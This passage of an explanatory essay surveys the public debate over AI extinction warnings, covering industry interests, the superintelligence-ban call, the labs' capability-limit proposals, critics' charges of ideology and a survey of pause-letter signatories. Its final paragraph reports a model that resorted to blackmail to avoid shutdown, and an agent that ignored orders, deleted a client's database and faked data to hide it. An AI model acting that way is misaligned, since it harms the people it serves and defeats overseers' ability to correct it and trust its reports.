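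Having an interest in the debate does not make the sceptics wrong either. In November 2023 an El País article by M. Jiménez quoted the Silicon Valley investor Marc Andreessen, who said the "AI risk cult" had all the hallmarks of a millenarian apocalypse cult. A technology investor has an obvious interest in keeping people calm about AI, and so did LeCun's employer, Meta.

The Future of Life Institute's call to prohibit superintelligence, reported in October 2025, is hard to reconcile with the claim that such warnings serve the industry, because leading AI companies say they are trying to build superintelligence. The Center for AI Safety reported in its newsletter that five Nobel laureates were among the early signatories. It also said that in polling released with the call, about two in three American adults thought nobody should create superintelligence, at least until it was proven safe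 and controllable. The analyst Dean Ball objected that the text did not explain how a ban would work and that enforcing one would be very hard. The blogger Scott Alexander replied that a statement of consensus can motivate people to work out the details.

Ball had a point, and Stuart Russell, one of the signatories, rather confirmed it. According to The Decoder, Russell described the text as a proposal to require adequate safety measures and not "a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", although the text uses the word "prohibition".

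By late 2026 the companies were proposing limits on themselves. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026) that on 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability and show adequate safeguards before passing each one. They proposed measuring ability by how well a model predicts text. Four days later, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan of Anthropic offered to collaborate but argued that this measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game.

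If the companies adopted binding limits, they would give up something valuable, which would be hard to explain as a smokescreen. So far they have only made proposals. The dispute over the yardstick also bears out Browning's prediction that the companies would help write their own rules.

Columnists were unimpressed by the industry's change of tone that autumn. *Otra película sobre el fin del mundo* (2026), a column in Chile's El Mostrador, advised readers to ask what the person or industry announcing an instant ethical conversion had given up, and what they gained if others believed it. In Spain, Artigas (2026), in *La IA se ha caído de un guindo*, accused the industry of avoiding supervision while having known its risks for years. This is almost the reverse of the charge made in 2023 by Pérez Colomé's sceptics, who suspected the companies of exaggerating a danger.

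### Ideology and present harms

Timnit Gebru told Pérez Colomé that the warnings came from a movement decades in the making, with the same billionaires funding OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic. She called Nick Bostrom its ideological father and cited a racist remark of his and his writing on "dysgenic pressures", the idea that humanity is in danger if less intelligent people have more children. Google had fired her after she warned about the biases and dangers of AI models. She asked where the executives and investors were "when we raised awareness about the real damage".

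Émile Torres argued that attention to AI itself gives AI companies "a kind of free rein", because people watch for a mysterious future mind instead of watching what the companies are doing. Torres described the ideology as a utopia in which humanity would need a digital brain to survive, invented by privileged white men who were trying to impose it on everyone else.

Nuria Oliver, the scientific director of the research institute ELLIS Alicante, had made a related argument in El País a month earlier, in her column against the pause. For longtermists, she wrote, progress means trillions of digital post-humans living in a computer simulation and colonising space. She argued that anyone who accepts that goal can justify ignoring poverty and inequality as long as these do not threaten it. She thought the letter made the same mistake about AI, and listed issues that were "noticeably absent" from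 it, including privacy, discrimination, poorly paid data workers, carbon emissions, manipulation, invented facts and the concentration of power.

That is too strong, because the letter's signatories complained about propaganda and unelected tech leaders and wanted developers to be liable for harm. But Oliver was right about the data workers and the carbon emissions, and right that six months was very little time to design AI governance, since the EU had already spent over two years on the AI Act.

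Bostrom's opinions about race are a good reason to distrust his vision of the future, but they have no bearing on whether engineers can control a system cleverer than they are. Hinton reached his fear by comparing how brains and computers share what they learn, which does not depend on Bostrom or on post-humans. The critics have a stronger argument when they ask whose survival counts. Torres (2025), in *Cuatro conceptos clave en la ética existencial del cuidado de la salud*, notes that "human extinction" has several meanings, which can lead to contradictory conclusions. If digital minds replaced everyone now alive, most people would call it extinction, but someone who regards those minds as our descendants might not. The 22-word statement does not define the term, so people with very different hopes could sign it.

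Signatories' own accounts offer a rough check on whether they neglected present harms. In the spring of 2023 two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, emailed the first hundred signatories of the pause letter who had public addresses, along with nearly every early signatory connected to MIT. They sent 143 emails, received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 signatories. Almost none had signed with much hope of a six-month pause, and a large majority did not foresee the apocalyptic scenario that parts of the letter describe. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong.

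They signed anyway because they wanted to slow development and get the attention of regulators and the public. Some also hoped to give cautious developers an excuse. Peter Reiner, a professor of psychiatry, thought the letter had probably slowed the companies down, though he admitted this was impossible to know. Alessandro Saffiotti, who also answered El País's questions, wanted to alert politicians and the public to the uncontrolled development and use of language models.

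Signatories of the pause letter told Struckman and Kupiec that they worried about false information, scams, lost jobs, emotional attachment to chatbots and the power of a few companies. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics in Bristol, was angry about the treatment of content moderators in Kenya. Many of these concerns are similar to those in Oliver's column. The sample is small, about a quarter of those contacted replied, and MIT is heavily overrepresented. The students also studied only the pause letter, and people who signed the sentence about extinction may have been more worried about extinction. Still, the interviews are hard to reconcile with the claim that the movement cares only about post-humans.

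The harms that Gebru and Oliver described have continued. In August 2025 El País published *Global 'beta' mode* (2025), an article whose circulating versions carry no byline. The writer noted that the apocalypses prophesied for self-serving reasons had not arrived, and described lawyers citing invented precedents, suicides after conversations with chatbots and fake pornographic videos of schoolgirls. Two years without an apocalypse is weak evidence against Hinton, who forecast that AI would overtake human intelligence in five to 20 years. A year later *The day that AI became the new villain of the movie* (2026), a technology article in the Catalan newspaper Ara, applied the language of the warnings to these everyday harms and claimed that a "low-intensity" extinction had already begun.

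The August 2025 article also undermines the division between present and future dangers. Its examples include a model that resorted to blackmail to avoid being shut down in an Anthropic experiment, and a software company's agent that ignored orders, deleted a client's database and generated false data to hide it. The database's owner would call the second incident a present harm, and someone who fears superintelligence would see it as an early, minor case of a system escaping control. In the article, Yoshua Bengio, who had signed both the pause letter and the extinction statement, asks for much greater caution in bringing existing systems into daily life.
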